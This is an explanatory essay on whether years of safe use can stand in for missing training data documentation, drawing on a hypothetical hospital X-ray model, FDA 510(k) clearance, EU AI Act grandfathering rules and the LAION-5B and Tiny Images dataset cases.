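# Can a long safe deployment record substitute for missing training data documentation?

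## Training data documentation, deployment records and where the question arises

Most AI systems in use today learned their task from examples collected by a developer. Training data documentation records where those data came from, how the developer selected and labelled them, and what they leave out. For many systems, nobody outside the company has this documentation, and for some, nobody has it at all. Yet some of these systems have been used for years without any known harm. A system's history of real use is called its deployment record. The question is whether that record can serve as evidence of safety in place of the missing documentation.

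In a hypothetical case, a hospital has used the same model for six years to sort chest X-rays. The model marks images with a possible tumour or collapsed lung, and a radiologist looks at those first. It has processed about 300,000 images, and nobody at the hospital knows of a patient it harmed. A larger firm has since bought the company that made the model, the engineers have left, and no record of the training data survives. A new safety officer has to decide whether to keep using the model.

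The safety officer needs assurance evidence, meaning material that justifies confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In industries such as nuclear power and air traffic control, engineers assemble this material into a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence plus an argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. The context matters because evidence that the model performs well on adults with one make of scanner does not support a claim about children scanned with another.

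### What the documentation contains

An assessor can check conventional software against a written specification. Machine learning largely lacks one. Paterson and colleagues point out that developers replace the detailed specification with representative data sets, from which the model learns its behaviour. To find out what the developers of the hospital's model wanted it to recognise, and in which patients, an assessor would have to examine the training images or a good description of them.

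| Item | What it would hold for the hospital's model | What an assessor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The clinics, scanner makes and years behind the images | Compares the origin of the data with the place of use; checks that no test image was also a training image |
| Selection | Rules for keeping or dropping images, such as "no blurred scans" | Looks for cases that the hospital sees daily and the model never met |
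| Labelling | Who marked the images, by what rules, and how often they disagreed | Judges whether the model learned correct answers |
| Population covered | Ages, sexes, ethnic groups and stages of disease, with numbers | Identifies patients for whom good performance remains unproven |
| Known gaps | Groups or conditions that the developer knew to be scarce or absent | Sets limits on use and decides where to test further |
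| Legal basis | The consent, licence or statute that allowed the use of the images | Checks whether the developer had the right to use them |

Paterson and colleagues sort the safety questions under four properties of the data. Relevance is how closely the data resemble the setting of use. Accuracy concerns distortions from collection, processing and labelling. Balance concerns the number of examples in each class, and they note that the examples that matter most for safety are often the hardest to get. Collapsed lungs, for example, are rare among routine X-rays. Completeness, the fourth property, is close to what the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* describes as coverage of all operating scenarios in the defined environment.

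Legal basis differs from the other items because a deployment record has no bearing on it. Correct readings, however many, cannot show that patients agreed to the use of their X-rays.

Records of where the data came from and how it was selected establish its provenance. "Provenance" can also mean the documented origin and development history of a whole system, including the earlier models it builds on. Medical software engineers call a component without adequate records of this kind "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP.

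A record of the training population can help a paediatrician who wants to know whether a device suits a nine-year-old. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read the official statements of intended use for 948 AI devices listed by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale. They found no mention of patient age for 565 of the devices. Another 102 had generic wording such as "all ages", with no registered trial that anyone could use to check whether children took part in the validation. The study examined labels, not training records, but where a label gives no help, a record of the training population would let the paediatrician make at least a first guess.

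### What a deployment record contains

A useful deployment record covers how much people have used a system, who they were, the conditions they used it in, which version was running, and which failures came to light. A system's operational profile is the mix of inputs and situations it meets and how often each occurs. If nine in ten of the hospital's patients are over sixty, the 300,000 readings are mostly evidence about people over sixty, which the count alone does not show.

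A deployment record may cover several versions of a product. The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on October 15, 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, and successive versions of one product can appear on it as separate entries. A six-year record under one brand name may therefore cover three different systems, each used for two years.

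Someone also has to collect and analyse data on a product's performance and harms after it goes on sale, which is called post-market surveillance. European law gives part of this job to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the EU's AI law, defines a post-market monitoring system as all the activities the provider uses to collect and review experience from use, so as to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. If the firm that bought the maker has dropped the product, nobody does this for the hospital's model, and the only record is what the hospital itself wrote down.

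A harm enters the deployment record only if somebody notices it, traces it to the model and reports it. If any of these steps fails, the record looks the same as if no harm had occurred. Suppose the model fails to mark an early tumour, and the radiologist gets to the image late in the day and misses it too. The patient learns of the cancer a year later at another clinic, where no one asks which software sorted the first X-ray, so the hospital's record shows no harm.

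It is hard to know how often failures go unreported, but there are reasons for worry. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports of adverse events for only 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 may be very safe, or their failures may have gone unreported. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of the FDA's adverse event database, gives some support to the second explanation. It found that much of the information in the database is missing or vague, and that risks stemming from the size or representativeness of the training data do not appear at all. If so, the database is weakest on the failures that training data documentation would help to predict.

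Hospitals do not reliably fill the gap by assessing AI tools themselves. One survey cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* found that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess their AI tools' accuracy. Another survey, of hospitals that had adopted AI, found that 70.7% assessed accuracy, which still leaves more than a quarter that did not.

The meaning of "harm" also varies. The EU definition of a serious incident, in Osborne Clarke's text, includes death, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A model that works markedly worse for one ethnic group could run for six years without anyone linking a death to it and still breach those rules.

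### How often the documentation is missing

Medical devices are the best place to count how often training data documentation is missing, because the FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises and researchers can read the summaries in bulk. These counts cover only public disclosure, and the FDA may have seen more than it published.

The most direct figures come from a study by Krista Chen of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, who looked at 24 AI systems for diagnosing or monitoring dementia that the FDA had authorised since 2015. According to *Want to Judge Data on FDA-Cleared AI Systems for Alzheimer's?* (2025), a news report on the study, the summaries for 14 systems had no data on the people whose records or scans were used for training, and 22 had no information on the data used for validation, the later check of the trained model.

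Larger surveys measure training data documentation less precisely. Lin and colleagues found no sample size in 368 of their 691 summaries and no demographic information in 660. Their abstract calls the first item "training sample size", but the results section refers only to sample sizes, so the figure probably mixes training data with test data. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and set aside 586 that contained no evidence on any of their criteria. Only 43 of the remaining 519, or just under 4% of all 1,105, had evidence of traceability, which includes the provenance of data and models. Even that figure probably overstates how often training data is documented, since the evidence they accepted consisted mostly of references to technical records, version control and testing procedures.

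*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a 2024 survey, went item by item through 14 medical AI products, many of them image readers like the hospital's. All 14 had information available on the kind of input they take and the output they give. Five had information on where their training data came from, three on when it was collected, and three on how it was labelled.

It is unclear whether reporting is improving. Salih and colleagues found no significant link between a device's year of clearance and the breadth of its reporting. Lin and colleagues compared devices cleared before 2021 with later ones and found that reporting of demographic bias checks rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, but reporting of safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

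Outside medicine, the main measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which each year scores the companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure items. Thirty-four of these concern the resources used to build the model, and 20 of the 34 concern data. The average score on the 34 was 9.2. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored three or less, so none of them can have met more than three of the 20 data items. One company scored all 34, so disclosure on this scale is possible. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but 55 of the 100 items were new and several others had become stricter, so the fall is not a clean measure of growing secrecy.

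### Lost, withheld or never made

All these surveys count missing information, which can be missing for more than one reason. Salih and colleagues note that a missing item in their data can mean that the manufacturer did not do the work, or that it did the work but did not publish it. What the safety officer should do next depends on the reason.

A company may withhold training data documentation because it regards its data sources as a trade secret or fears a copyright suit. The documentation still exists, so the obvious remedy is to let an outside assessor read it under a confidentiality agreement. Accepting a deployment record instead would reward the company for withholding the documentation.

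When records existed but were lost, as in the hospital's case, someone may have examined them before the loss, perhaps a regulator whose file survives, and former employees may remember the main facts. The loss alone does not suggest that anybody did careless work.

It is worse if the records were never made. No one checked whether the data suited the intended use, because there were no records to check, and their absence is some evidence of how the developer worked. The gap can also pass from one developer to the next, since a company that trains on another's data set cannot document what the supplier never recorded. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review that found major gaps in the documentation of more than 75% of the COVID-19 data sets most often reused for AI.

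The situations can overlap in one product. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness* describes a trial of a reporting questionnaire on three medical AI tools. The main obstacles were business constraints and limited information from external data sets, though the evidence was anecdotal. None of the larger surveys separates the causes, so there is no good estimate of how many systems are in the hospital's position.

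### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires much of this documentation. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems, which include many medical and safety-related uses, must manage their data with attention to origin, collection, labelling, possible bias and gaps. The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Annex IV requires the technical file that providers keep for the authorities to describe the training data, their provenance and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

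Neither Article 10 nor Annex IV of the EU AI Act lets a provider substitute years of safe use for the required records, although the Act partly exempts systems that were on the market before its duties began to apply. According to Osborne Clarke's text, a 2026 amendment also allows limits on some of these duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety law, if that law protects people at least as well.

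### Three views

There are three views of what the safety officer should conclude. The first is that a long record can be enough, because 300,000 readings of real patients are better evidence about this model in this hospital than any description of the images it learned from. The second is that nothing replaces the documentation, because without it nobody can tell which patients or conditions have not been tested in deployment. The third is that a record can compensate for missing documentation under certain conditions, for instance if the software and the patient population have stayed the same and the hospital had a working way of catching errors.

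The disagreement is largely about questions that evidence can address. One is the statistical question of how much safety a given number of uses without failure proves. Others are whether the record still applies after a change of scanner, patients or software, and whether anyone would have noticed a failure if one had occurred. A model may also have a fault that only a rare trigger activates, in which case even a perfect record of ordinary use could mislead. If tests today or a reconstruction of the lost data can supply what the missing documentation would have supplied, the safety officer may not have to choose between the deployment record and the documentation.

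## The view that a long record can be enough

People who hold the first view point out that training data documentation is indirect evidence. An assessor who reads that a model learned from 80,000 X-rays of adults at four clinics still has to infer how it will handle an image from a fifth. That inference can fail, since two models trained on the same images can treat new ones differently. A deployment record avoids this inference because it shows how the hospital's model sorted 300,000 images from the hospital's own scanners.

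Medicine often accepts evidence of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years, relying on what they saw in patients, before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it acts. Such reliance can go wrong, though. Researchers only linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections, around 1980. People who defend relying on a long record can answer that a description of aspirin's manufacture wouldn't have revealed the danger either, and that experience with the drug eventually did.

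Their second argument is that withdrawing a working system can do harm. The hospital takes about 50,000 X-rays a year. If one in 500 shows a collapsed lung, that is about 100 a year. Without the model, radiologists would read X-rays in order of arrival, and some of those 100 patients would wait hours longer. A newer model with perfect documentation would have no record in this hospital and would make errors of its own.

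This argument needs evidence that the model helps, and the absence of known harm is not evidence of a benefit. A hospital could measure the benefit by comparing waiting times for urgent cases with and without the model. If the benefit is real, it is a good reason to keep the model running during an investigation, but a much weaker reason not to investigate.

The third argument is about fairness. When the engineers built the model, they may not have been required to keep detailed records of the training images. Demanding those records now, when nobody can produce them, amounts to banning the product for breaking a rule that did not exist. That is a fair point about how to treat the company, but the patient runs the same risk whether or not the company has a good excuse.

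### How US device law built on existing use

Lawmakers face all these arguments when they write rules for products already in use. They often respond with grandfathering, which lets existing products stay on the market without meeting the new rule. The US Congress did this for medical devices in 1976, and the arrangement grew into the main route by which devices, including AI devices, reach American hospitals.

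Before the Medical Device Amendments of May 28, 1976, companies could sell most devices without asking the FDA first. The Amendments sorted devices into three classes by risk. For the riskiest, Class III, they introduced premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to give reasonable assurance, usually with clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

Applying this requirement at once to every device on sale would have left hospitals short of devices, so Congress let existing ones stay on the market. Those in Class III needed approval only after the FDA specifically demanded it, which took decades for some types.

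This would have left the makers of old devices with the market to themselves, since a new pacemaker lead, for example, would have needed years of trials while an old lead of the same kind needed none. To prevent this, Congress let a new device avoid premarket approval if it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and names an earlier, legally marketed device, called the predicate device, for comparison.

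The FDA then works through a short series of questions:

1. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the new device fails.
2. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, they are substantially equivalent.
3. If the technology differs, do the differences raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness? If they do, the new device fails.
4. If they do not, do the manufacturer's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

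A device that passes receives "clearance" and can then serve as a predicate itself, so clearances form chains. Suppose device A was on sale in 1970. The FDA clears B in 1985 as equivalent to A, C in 1998 as equivalent to B, and D in 2012 as equivalent to C. Each comparison may be reasonable, yet D may resemble A only distantly. Nobody had to show that A was safe by the standard of premarket approval.

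The chain of predicates behind an AI device can instead start with a device the FDA examined. Since 1997 the FDA has also had a route called De Novo, in which it judges a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device on evidence about the device itself. In 2018 it used this route for ContaCT, software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes on brain scans. Later products that sort images by urgency, including chest X-ray models, can name software of this type as a predicate.

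Even so, the comparison may not apply well to an AI model, because much of its behaviour comes from its training data. Two image-sorting products can have the same intended use and similar technology but be trained on data from entirely different patients. The first product's years of use then show very little about the second, so the manufacturer's test results have to show that the second works.

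### How the FDA and the industry defend the route

The device industry argues that most new devices are modest improvements on familiar ones, and that requiring a full trial for each would delay better products without making patients much safer. It also cites recall data. Ralph Hall, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, studied the most serious class of recall, which covers products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. He told a US Senate committee in 2011 that more than 99.5% of the 510(k) submissions he assessed had not led to such a recall between 2005 and 2009.

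The FDA has taken a similar position. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended replacing the route. The FDA replied that it should improve the route but not abolish it. In 2018 the agency's leaders acknowledged that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old. They did not regard those devices as unsafe, but they wanted manufacturers to compare new products with newer predicates.

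Hall's figure is reassuring about the route as a whole, but less so than it first appears. The FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way in 2017. If one in 200 led to a recall of the most serious kind, that year's clearances would include about 16 dangerous products. The average covers surgical gloves and wheelchairs as well as implants, and some cleared hip implants and surgical meshes later injured many patients. A recall rate is itself a kind of deployment record, so it omits failures that nobody noticed or reported.

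### Older high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts older systems under Article 111, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote in July 2026. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, a system is exempt if it reached the EU market or entered service before December 2, 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the cut-off is August 2, 2028. The original article, reproduced by Springlex (2024), had a single cut-off of August 2, 2026.

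Most exempt systems come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after the cut-off. The one large exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they have not changed. The Act's outright bans apply to old and new systems alike, and certain large EU databases have a separate timetable.

The 2028 date would apply to the hospital's model. A private hospital could run it indefinitely, provided the design stayed the same. If the hospital counts as a public authority and the maker intended the model for such bodies, the 2030 deadline applies, and somebody will have to produce records that no longer exist, even though the model has the same 300,000 readings behind it in both cases.

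The exemption applies to a type and model of system, not to each copy. In recital 39, part of the regulation's introductory explanatory text, the European Union states that one unit lawfully on the market before the cut-off is enough. The provider can then keep selling units of the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design doesn't change. In 2032, a clinic could therefore buy its first copy of a model that came out in July 2028.

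It is harder to tell when a change ends the exemption. The Act does not define a "significant change" in design, but a recital to the original Act treats it as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The text published by Osborne Clarke defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a system meets those requirements. An exempt system has never had to go through one, so there may be no list of planned changes to compare a new change with, and no earlier state of compliance for it to affect. It is therefore unclear whether retraining the hospital's model on recent X-rays would count as a significant change.

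### The charge of a loophole

In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection bodies, jointly objected to a similar exemption in the Commission's first draft of the Act. They found the threshold of "significant change" unclear and wanted systems already in operation to meet all the requirements after a transition period.

Critics have more to object to in the 2026 wording. As of December 2026 neither cut-off has passed, so a company can still put a poorly documented hiring tool on the market and keep the exemption for years. The company then has a reason not to improve the tool, because retraining it on better data could make the whole Act apply to it. As Article 111 is worded, the exemption covers the whole Act, including the duties to monitor systems after sale and to report serious incidents. A provider can therefore avoid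 both documenting the training data and keeping the kind of deployment record that might make up for missing documentation.

The legislators' reply is mainly practical. The European Union says that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, that compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and that providers needed time and clear rules. Supporters can add that only systems lawfully on the market qualify, that commercial software rarely stays unchanged for long, and that other laws still apply.

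This reply is fairly strong for medical devices, because EU device law separately requires manufacturers to monitor products after sale. It is weaker for a hiring tool. Discrimination and data protection law still apply, but they do not require the tool's maker to track errors as a device manufacturer must. The appeal to time is also odd because the exemption, which Recital 39 calls a "grace period", has no end date outside the public sector.

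### Older general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models get shorter and more visible relief. The duty to publish a summary of training content began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider of an older model can omit required information if, despite its best efforts, the information is unavailable or retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must state and justify any such omission in the published summary.

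The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that providers of these older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn data if that is impossible or the information is missing. Providers must disclose and justify such cases too. A provider that publishes no summary at all risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

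This is better for outsiders than a silent exemption, because anyone deciding whether to build on the model can see what is missing. But "unavailable" covers both lost records and records that a company never made, and the summary is much thinner than full training data documentation. It is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, and it lists items such as the most heavily scraped websites. An assessor with a complete summary would still know little about how people labelled the data or which cases were scarce.

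The European Commission excuses gaps in an older model's training data documentation because the provider cannot fill them. It never asks whether the model has a good safety record.

### Safe reference models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the 510(k) idea. Providers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it was published on July 10, 2025, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. As of September 2026, the Commission had listed no later version.

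That chapter concerns "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. In Appendix 2, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out when a model can be a "safe reference model" for one of these risks. It has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, has received the report.
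- The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into the model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies and safety measures.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk from the model is unacceptable.

A release date alone can therefore satisfy the first condition, so a model released on July 9, 2025 meets it as well as one that millions of people had used for two years. Experience with the model counts only under the third condition, and only against the model, since a serious incident could disqualify it. Nobody has to show how much the model has been used or how well anyone watched for problems.

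The second condition is easier to meet for a model that the signatory developed itself, because Samwald and colleagues presume sufficient visibility in that case. For another company's model, the signatory needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Training data is not among the listed characteristics, although the code lists reviews of training data, for instance to find tampering, as one way to investigate a risk. A company that had lost the training records of its own older model would still be presumed to have sufficient visibility, but a serious enough gap might count as a reasonable ground for doubt under the third condition.

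A provider can then treat a second model as "similarly safe or safer" than the reference model if three conditions hold. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. The second model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must also not know of any other difference that could be expected to increase the risk materially. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the code, specifies that the benchmarks should cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. If information about the reference model is poor, the provider has to allow a wider safety margin.

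A model that qualifies may skip these checks:

| Check | What the provider would otherwise do | Limit on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Have qualified independent evaluators test the model for the risk | Applies risk by risk |
| Outside access after release | Give independent evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safety measures | Applies risk by risk |
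| Six-monthly reports | Send the AI Office regular updates on its most capable models | The model must qualify for every risk identified |
| Published summaries | Publish short versions of its safety framework and model report where necessary | For the framework, all the provider's models must qualify |

All four checks let someone outside the company examine the model or the company's reasoning. The remaining work is mostly the company's own. The company still tests the model, monitors it after release and reports serious incidents. It must also justify to the AI Office why both the reference model and the new one meet the criteria, so the regulator can challenge the comparison.

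If a widely available model can already give a certain amount of help with a cyberattack, a weaker model probably adds little to the danger. This reasoning is sensible for risks that grow with capability, but it applies much less well to a fault peculiar to one model, because a model can score lower than the model it is compared with on every benchmark and still have learned something harmful from undocumented data.

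The code also seems to guard against long chains better than the 510(k) route. A model released since the code can become a reference only after the full assessment. If its provider skipped parts of that assessment because the model was "similarly safe", the model arguably does not qualify, though Samwald and colleagues do not settle the point. If a reference model loses its status, a provider relying on it has six months to find another or carry out the checks it skipped. Under 510(k), by contrast, a device generally keeps its clearance when its predicate turns out to be faulty.

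### Permission and proof

Grandfathering conflates permission to keep a product on the market with proof that it is safe. Many countries let people drive cars built before seat belts became compulsory, and nobody takes this as evidence that the cars are as safe as new ones. These countries allow the cars because scrapping them would be expensive and unfair to their owners. Both can be good reasons, but they don't show how risky the cars are.

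US law distinguishes the two claims more clearly than its critics sometimes acknowledge. FDA rules treat it as misleading for a manufacturer to present 510(k) clearance as official approval of a device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the manufacturer of a pacemaker lead that failed argued that federal clearance protected it from a lawsuit over the lead's design. The Supreme Court disagreed because the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". In 2008 the Court did protect a manufacturer whose device had gone through premarket approval, because the FDA had examined that device's safety directly.

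The FDA can fairly object that the current test does require a new device to be as safe and effective as its predicate. But if nobody knows how often the predicate fails, showing that the new device is just as safe doesn't establish how often either one fails.

These laws therefore give little support to the first view. The 1976 Amendments, Article 111 and the code's first condition all depend on a date, and none requires a minimum amount of failure-free use. A system first sold the day before the cut-off gets the same treatment as the hospital's model with its six-year record.

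This does not refute their argument about evidence, since 300,000 readings are still far more informative than a date of sale. But it means that if a lawyer assures the safety officer that the hospital may keep the model, that assurance covers only the law. Article 111 does not require anyone to investigate whether the readings show the model to be safe.

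## The view that nothing replaces the documentation

People who hold the second view can accept everything in the hospital's deployment record. They object that the safety officer also needs answers that no amount of use can provide, and that accepting the record in place of documentation would encourage other developers to keep none.

### Where the model was never taught

A deployment record covers only inputs that occurred. If a hospital has never X-rayed a child under five, its record contains nothing about such children, and a safety officer reading through past cases may not notice that they are missing. Training data documentation can reveal the gap before the first such child arrives.

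Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, show how an engineer might look for gaps in training data. Their example is a system that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. They distinguish seven times of day, seven types of weather and eight degrees to which something hides the sign, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. The engineer can then search the training images for each combination and find, for instance, that none shows a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning, which a car might not meet in years of driving.

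The AI company DeepMind built a model that detects acute kidney failure, and 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. A hospital that treats mostly men could use such a model for years without trouble and still know little about its accuracy for women.

This view assumes that the contents of the training data predict how a model performs. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, using CLIP models, which match images with captions. They chose test images that combined objects found in the training data, but never together. For each image, they counted the training examples of each object and took the geometric mean of the counts, which a rare object lowers more than it lowers the ordinary average. If one object appears in 1,000,000 training examples and another in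 100, the geometric mean is 10,000, while the ordinary average is about 500,000. The geometric mean predicted how well the models matched these images and captions, so someone who can count the training examples can forecast performance on some inputs that did not appear in training.

Other research is less encouraging about what documentation can predict. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between how often a concept's name appears in the training text and when a language model acquires the concept. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) presented a way to predict a model's errors, and simple counts of training examples could not explain its success. In an experiment described in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), researchers planted rare tasks in the training text of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Larger models learned rare tasks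 that smaller ones did not, so identical documentation can describe one model that handles a rare case and another that fails on it.

An assessor without the developer's records can also sometimes guess what the training data lacks. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so *GuessBench* (2025) instead used word counts from Dolma, a public collection of text. GPT-4o was better at guessing what a Minecraft build depicted when the answer was a common word in Dolma. Similarly, a radiologist could guess that a general collection of chest X-rays includes few from small children.

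Documentation is therefore useful for identifying where a model needs testing, but much less useful for predicting the results. Hawkins and colleagues concede that data alone cannot guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements.

### Questions that performance cannot answer

Correct readings cannot show that patients consented, or settle questions of copyright, personal data or illegal content. Such problems went unnoticed for a long time in two well-known image collections.

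Three computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built 80 Million Tiny Images. According to Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020), they created it in 2006 with nouns copied from WordNet, a database of English words. A program searched the web for each noun and saved the images it found under that noun. Researchers had used the collection for more than a decade when Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found racist and sexist slurs among the labels, with photographs of people filed under them. The creators had estimated that 23% of the 79 million images, or about 18 million, contained people. Prabhu and Birhane counted none of these as consensual.

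MIT withdrew the collection within days of press enquiries. Its creators said in a statement, reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), that the 32-by-32-pixel images were too small for anyone to be sure of removing every offensive one by hand.

Ordinary use was unlikely to expose the slurs. Many researchers worked only with CIFAR-10, a subset with ten harmless labels such as "frog" and "truck". People could use a model trained on it for years without seeing the rest of the parent collection.

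In March 2022, the non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a larger and more recent collection that lists 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Stability AI, which helped to fund the collection, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on part of it. Less than two years after the release, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the collection included child sexual abuse material. Thiel worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse. Its article *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, so they did not have to view any.

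Researchers found 3,226 suspected cases of child sexual abuse material in LAION's dataset, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries. The researchers called the confirmed figure "a significant undercount", according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). LAION (2024) later compared the whole dataset with lists of known material and removed 2,236 links, which it called an upper bound. That bound covers only material already on those lists, and the exact fingerprints LAION used would miss a resized copy.

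In a passage quoted by 404 Media, the Stanford researchers noted that a model can combine the concepts of sexual activity and children whether or not its training data contained abuse images. So neither an abusive output from Stable Diffusion nor years of harmless ones could have settled whether such images were in its training data.

Both cases support the claim that these questions cannot be answered from a record of use. They do not make that record weaker evidence of safety, since a patient's consent has no effect on whether a model detects a tumour. The safety officer could reasonably conclude that the hospital's model is safe and still have to stop using it because nobody can show that its maker obtained the X-rays lawfully.

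### A reward for keeping no records

Suppose two companies finish similar X-ray models in the same month. One spends a year recording the sources of its training data, checking labels and filling gaps. The other starts selling at once and keeps no records, so five years later it has the longer deployment record. If a regulator accepts that record in place of documentation, the second company gains a year of sales without penalty, and its competitors have a reason to skip documentation too. Its first patients also served as test subjects, without the consent and close monitoring of a clinical trial.

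Medical device companies respond to differences in regulatory requirements. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) found that the lighter requirements of the 510(k) route, which clears a new device by comparison with an older one, encouraged manufacturers to prefer it to full premarket approval. This does not show that manufacturers would stop keeping records.

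Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published the links to the images. A company that collected the same images and kept its list secret could have avoided the scandal. If regulators also accept years of use in place of documentation, companies would have even less reason to publish what they trained on.

A regulator could weaken the incentive by accepting deployment records only for systems sold before a date that has already passed. Some careless companies would still benefit, but no new company could plan on doing so. Article 111 of the EU AI Act does the opposite, because its cut-off dates are still in the future.

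The argument is also about which rule to adopt, and it is not evidence of how safe a particular model is. The engineers who built the hospital's model have left, so refusing to consider its deployment record would mainly burden the hospital and its patients.

### Tracing a fault

The hospital's model might start missing collapsed lungs in emergency patients. One possible cause is that many of the patients with collapsed lungs in its training images already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment. The model may have learned to recognise the tube, which new emergency patients do not have. With the training data documentation, an engineer could find the original images, count the drains and warn other companies that used images from the same clinics. The deployment record would show only which patients the model missed.

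LAION-5B shows how records can help after a failure. When LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, anyone with the old list of links could compare the two and delete whatever was missing from the new one. LAION had also removed millions of harmless links, so the comparison did not reveal which of the missing links led to abuse images. A developer with no record of its sources might not have known that it had anything to delete. But deleting the images does not change a model already trained on them.

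Poor records can also keep a faulty product in circulation. The Institute of Medicine found that the FDA's data systems could not trace the history of 510(k) decisions. An unsafe device could still serve as a predicate because the FDA had no systematic way to find it.

An engineer can sometimes find the cause of a fault without documentation, for instance by erasing the drain from an image and running the model again. Finding other affected products is harder. Even complete documentation for the hospital's model would name only that model's sources, so the makers of the other products would need to have recorded theirs as well.

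### The Institute of Medicine's report

The Institute of Medicine's 2011 report is the fullest official statement of this view, although it deals with clinical evidence, not training data. The FDA had asked the institute whether the 510(k) route protected patients and promoted innovation. The institute wrote that Congress had intended the route as a temporary measure to help the FDA classify every device on the market.

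The committee traced the chains of predicates back to devices on sale before the 1976 Amendments. Expert panels had sorted those devices into risk classes by type, but nobody had systematically assessed whether individual devices were safe and effective, so equivalence to one of them was little evidence that a new device was. The FDA also rarely rejected a claim of equivalence. About 15% of the moderate- and high-risk submissions it decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and the agency found 99.5% of those equivalent.

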